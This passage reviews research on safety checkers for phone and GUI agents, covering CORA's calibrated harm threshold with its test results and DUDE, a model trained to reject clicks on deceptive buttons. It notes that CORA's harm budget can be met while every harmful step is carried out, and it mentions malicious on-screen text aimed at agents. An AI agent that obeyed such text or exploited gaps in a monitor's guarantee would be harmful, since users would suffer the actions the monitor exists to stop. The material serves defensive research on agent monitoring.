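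CORA sets its threshold on held-out steps that carry a label for harm. If h of n steps are harmful and would still pass, the program picks the highest threshold for which

(h + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the user's harm budget. Unlike SafeGround, this doesn't count a harmless misclick as an error. But the budget is a share of all steps, including the safe ones. If only 2% of an agent's steps are harmful, carrying out every one of them meets a budget of 5%.

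In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, the program carried out 90.0% of the steps, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and carried out. Feng and colleagues also tried a risk model that received the screen but not the proposed action, so it couldn't distinguish a tap on "Cancel" from one on "Confirm Transfer". At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this version let through 80.5% of steps, compared with 85.8% for the full version. When each version had its own calibrated threshold, the results were almost the same. The screen-only version carried out 90.2% of steps, and 2.7% of all steps were both harmful and carried out.

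On 150 phone tasks designed to provoke harm, 5.3% of the steps CORA carried out were harmful, compared with 6.4% for the phone agent AutoGLM without safeguards. CORA also carried out more of the proposed steps, 80% against 44%. Taps on the wrong button fall under only one of the three kinds of harm in these tasks. The other two are harmful requests and malicious text on the screen, so the result doesn't show how well CORA stops misclicks.

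Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, train a system called DUDE to judge whether each proposed click would hit a legitimate control, a deceptive one (such as a fake download button) or nothing useful. The training screenshots have one box around the correct target and, where there is a deceptive element, a second box around that. In training, the penalty for approving a deceptive click is ten times the basic penalty for rejecting a legitimate one.

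That ratio works like a threshold. Suppose the checker must call a click either legitimate or deceptive, with the same confidence either way, and p is the chance that it is deceptive. If a correct judgement scores 1, approval scores (1 − p) − 10p on average and rejection scores p − (1 − p). Approval scores higher only when p is below 2/13, or about 15%. With equal penalties the threshold would be 50%, and with a ratio of 100 to 1 it would be about 2%.

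On 200 tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell for a deceptive element 23.5% of the time without DUDE and 1.5% with it, and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. With a smaller model as the checker, the agent never fell for one, but it completed only 35.5% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ordinary Delete buttons, but the same training could cover them if annotators drew the second box around a destructive control next to the target.
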